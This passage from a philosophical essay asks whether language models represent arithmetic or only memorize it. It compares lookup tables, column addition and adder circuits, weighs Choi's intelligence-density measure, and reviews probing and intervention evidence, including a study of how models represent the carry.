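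Yetman makes robustness depend on the task, so shallow matching can meet the demand for robust behaviour. He discusses work by McCoy and colleagues in which BERT had to judge whether one sentence implied another, and it tended to answer yes whenever the second used only words from the first. By that rule, "the judge thanked the lawyer" implies "the lawyer thanked the judge". The rule worked well on common test sets but failed on one that the researchers designed to expose it. Yetman would count the rule as robust if we want to explain BERT's scores on the common tests, but the failures matter much more if we want to know whether BERT understands language.

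This makes the condition rather weak. Even an exact lookup table is robust on a narrow enough task, as a 12-by-12 multiplication table never fails on its own 144 questions. So the four conditions can separate shallow matching from something better only once we specify which feature a state is supposed to represent and over what range of prompts. We can then test a sceptic's claim that a model tracks only wording by giving the model altered versions of familiar problems.

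### From memorized sums to a method

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and B. A. Levinstein ask whether a model that memorizes, and extends what it has memorized with shallow rules of thumb, could represent anything. Their answer depends on the theory of representation. Memorization is compatible with theories that require only carrying information about the world, but perhaps not with theories that require a robust model of the world or the kind of reasoning we ordinarily attribute to people.

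The 10^20-row table shows how much these theories differ. The table does no reasoning about numbers, but each row carries information about two numbers and causes the right output. If training had produced the table because it gave correct sums, it might even satisfy theories that require a representation to have been selected for its function.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence shows that language models do more than memorize. They cite work by Nanda and colleagues on grokking in a network trained on modular (clock-style) addition. The network first memorized the training problems and took about 10,000 passes through them to learn a general method. It then lost the parts that had stored individual answers.

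This is good evidence that training can replace a table with a method. It is weaker evidence about language models in general, because modular addition has one exact rule and the network had nothing else to learn, while most conversation has no such rule. Goldstein and Levinstein go too far when they conclude that language models "do not simply use shallow heuristics", because Othello-GPT, another of their examples, seems to track the board with a large collection of local rules.

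### Blending and the size of the pieces

Millière and Buckner argue that language models flexibly blend patterns from training text, which falls between memorizing answers and learning an exact rule. They think this blending already makes the models more than Blockheads. They point to empiricist philosophers who thought that sufficiently flexible copying of abstract patterns from experience could be the basis of intelligence, and even of creativity.

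Whether blending is better than lookup depends on what gets blended. Suppose a pupil can only copy from a book of worked sums. If she joins the left half of one total to the right half of another, she will often be wrong, because she has ignored the carry between them. But if she copies one column at a time, always matching both the digits and the carry, she will get every new sum right. Three hundred worked sums of random ten-digit numbers would almost certainly contain all 200 combinations of two digits and a carry that she needs.

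When the patterns are that small, blending them is column addition. Everything she writes comes from the book, but the book doesn't specify which column to copy next or that the carries have to match. "The model only recombines its training text" could describe either way of using the book. Millière and Buckner's position is plausible if the patterns are small and abstract and the model chooses them well, but both conditions have to be shown for each kind of task.

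Block might not be impressed by either pupil. He suggests that the "richness" his machine lacks may have something to do with applying abstract principles of problem solving and learning. Column addition is an abstract principle, and a pocket calculator can follow a similar one, but few people think a calculator is intelligent. A system can therefore be more than a lookup table and still fall well short of what Block wants.

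Column addition, which reduces 10^20 rows to 200, might be one of the memory-saving tricks that Block allows his machine. We can't say whether it is only a trick or a small step towards intelligence without a definition of richness, which Block doesn't give.

### Counting outputs per bit

Choi's score, on which large lookup tables do badly, might help. He calls it *intelligence density* and defines it as

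log *N* ÷ *C*,

where *N* is the number of independent outputs a system can produce in response to different inputs, and *C* is the length of the system's full description in bits. He counts two outputs as independent if knowing one doesn't help to describe the other more briefly. More formally, let *K*(*x*) be the length of the shortest program that prints *x*, and *K*(*x*|*y*) the length of the shortest program that prints *x* when given *y*. Outputs *x* and *y* are independent if *K*(*x*|*y*) is about equal to *K*(*x*), and *K*(*y*|*x*) to *K*(*y*).

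This condition prevents a system from scoring well just by producing a lot of output. A river responds to many different slopes, but always by flowing downhill, so Choi gives it a density near zero. A pseudo-random number generator produces numbers that look unrelated, but a short program can compute each one from the last.

Choi focuses on how the density changes as the problems get bigger. In these terms, a system *knows* a domain if *N* grows without limit while *C* stays fixed, so the density also grows without limit. The table below compares three ways of adding. It assumes that the column method takes 2,000 bits, including the instructions. For the circuit, it assumes five logic gates for each binary digit and uses Choi's figure of about 4 bits to describe each gate.

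| Way of adding | Density for ten-digit numbers | Density for twenty-digit numbers | Choi's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table of sums | 2 × 10^−20 | 2 × 10^−40 | Memorizes |
| Adder circuit | 0.1 | 0.1 | Computes but does not know |
| Column method | 0.03 | 0.07 | Knows |

The column method scores below the circuit at first but overtakes it at about thirty digits, so Choi looks at growth rather than the score for any one size.

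(These figures follow Choi in counting pairs of inputs. Many pairs have the same total, so counting different totals would roughly halve the logarithm of *N*, but the pattern would be the same.)

The measure does not depend on whether the answers are right. A child who had learned a wrong carry rule could score as well as one who had learned the correct one. Choi accepts this and treats correctness as a separate question. He also admits that a source of truly random numbers would technically meet his criterion.

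### An adder circuit and a language model

The adder circuit is the hardest case for Choi. It applies the same small set of gates at every digit and passes the carry to the next, much as the child does. It fails his test because *C* grows in proportion to log *N*, so the density stays the same.

But this result depends on counting every gate. An engineer could instead describe a 64-digit binary adder as "64 copies of this part, connected in a row", and for a thousand digits she would only have to change the number. Counted that way, *C* hardly grows, and the density rises without limit. The level of description therefore affects the verdict here, although Choi says it can't because it changes *C* only by a constant factor.

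His criterion is also hard to reconcile with his listing language models among the systems that know. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters of 16 bits each, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and room for a million tokens of context. Specifying one token takes about 17 bits, so the logarithm of the number of possible prompts is about 17 million. Describing the model takes 16 trillion bits. If the model gives one output for each prompt, its density can't exceed 17 million divided by 16 trillion, or about 0.000001. A lookup table with a million 20-bit entries has the same density.

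Choi says that systems covering many subjects will have a low density, so a low score alone doesn't count against the model. But the score can't keep growing, because the model's parameters are fixed and its context limit sets the longest sum it can read. By the strict criterion, such a model doesn't know addition any more than a 64-digit adder does.

Choi avoids this conclusion by treating the context as working space outside the system, like the man's scratchpad. But the man can always fetch more paper, while a model whose context is full has to drop or condense some of it. The comparison works better if the model can keep notes in files and reread them. The model and its files could then, in principle, add numbers of any length.

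In practice, it would also have to be extremely reliable. If it had an independent 99.99 per cent chance of getting each column right, it would get a whole 10,000-digit sum right only about 37 per cent of the time. People would fail the strict criterion too, because they would die before finishing a long enough sum.

Choi also offers a more practical standard. Instead of letting problem size go to infinity, an examiner can choose problems too large for anyone to have stored the answers. That seems reasonable, but it repeats the counting argument, and a 64-digit binary adder would pass, so the standard no longer makes the distinction he wanted to draw.

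He also suggests checking whether each step follows from the one before by a short, regular rule. This gives better evidence, but it requires seeing the steps.

### Maha's drive home

Yetman uses an example to show how little we can learn about someone's method from their success. Maha is driving home from work along a route she has memorized when her partner calls and asks her to pick up the children from school. She has never driven to the school from where she is. She arrives home with the children, and we know nothing else about the trip.

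She may have used a map, on her phone or in her head. She may have tried every possible route until she found the school. Or she may have a habit of turning right when she is lost, which happens to lead to the school from anywhere in the area. Only the map is a representation of the neighbourhood in Yetman's sense. Failure would be just as hard to interpret, because her map might have been inaccurate, or it might have been perfect but a road was closed for construction.

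Yetman concludes that no behaviour is diagnostic of representation. That is true if "diagnostic" means conclusive, but Maha's single arrival at the school is very little evidence, and more trials could narrow down her method. If she arrived quickly from a hundred different places, she probably wasn't trying every route, and if she also coped with closed roads, she probably wasn't just turning right. Similarly, a language model's success on enough varied prompts can rule out a full lookup table, though several more compact methods could still explain it.

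Researchers can look inside the model to choose between them. One technique is to train a *probe*, a small separate network that predicts a feature of the input from the numbers inside the model. Yetman's example is a probe that predicts whether the text given to a translation model was English or French. If the probe succeeds, those numbers must contain that information.

But the model may not use that information. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that a sophisticated probe could extract the list of moves from Othello-GPT and compute the board itself, even if the model had never done so. A probe can also track the wrong feature. Yetman describes an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann in which probes seemed to detect whether a language model was reading a true statement. Their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, sometimes to below chance.

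Researchers therefore also change the numbers and see what happens to the output, as Li and colleagues did with Othello-GPT. In Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, Templeton and colleagues found a pattern that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they raised it to ten times its original strength, the model's output mentioned the bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have, and even described the model as the bridge. A pattern may still matter even if changing it has no effect, because the model may have a second way of producing the same output.

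For addition, the relevant evidence is whether a model represents the carry. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) examined the internal states of language models as they added several numbers. The models wrote each total from left to right, so they needed the carry into a column before they had written the digits to its right. The internal states formed ten groups, one for each possible output digit, and errors were common in the zones between groups. Within each group, the states separated further according to the incoming carry. For example, a model writes 1 both when a column's digits add up to 11 with no incoming carry and when they add up to 10 with an incoming carry of 1, but its internal states differ in the two cases.

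A table of complete sums would not need that distinction, so the finding is some evidence that the models add by columns. The evidence would be stronger if changing the internal state from "no carry" to "carry 1" raised the next digit by one, with 9 becoming 0. If the same change worked in thousands of unrelated sums, the model would be reusing one mechanism, as the child reuses a row of her table. If every sum needed a different change, stored answers would be a more likely explanation.
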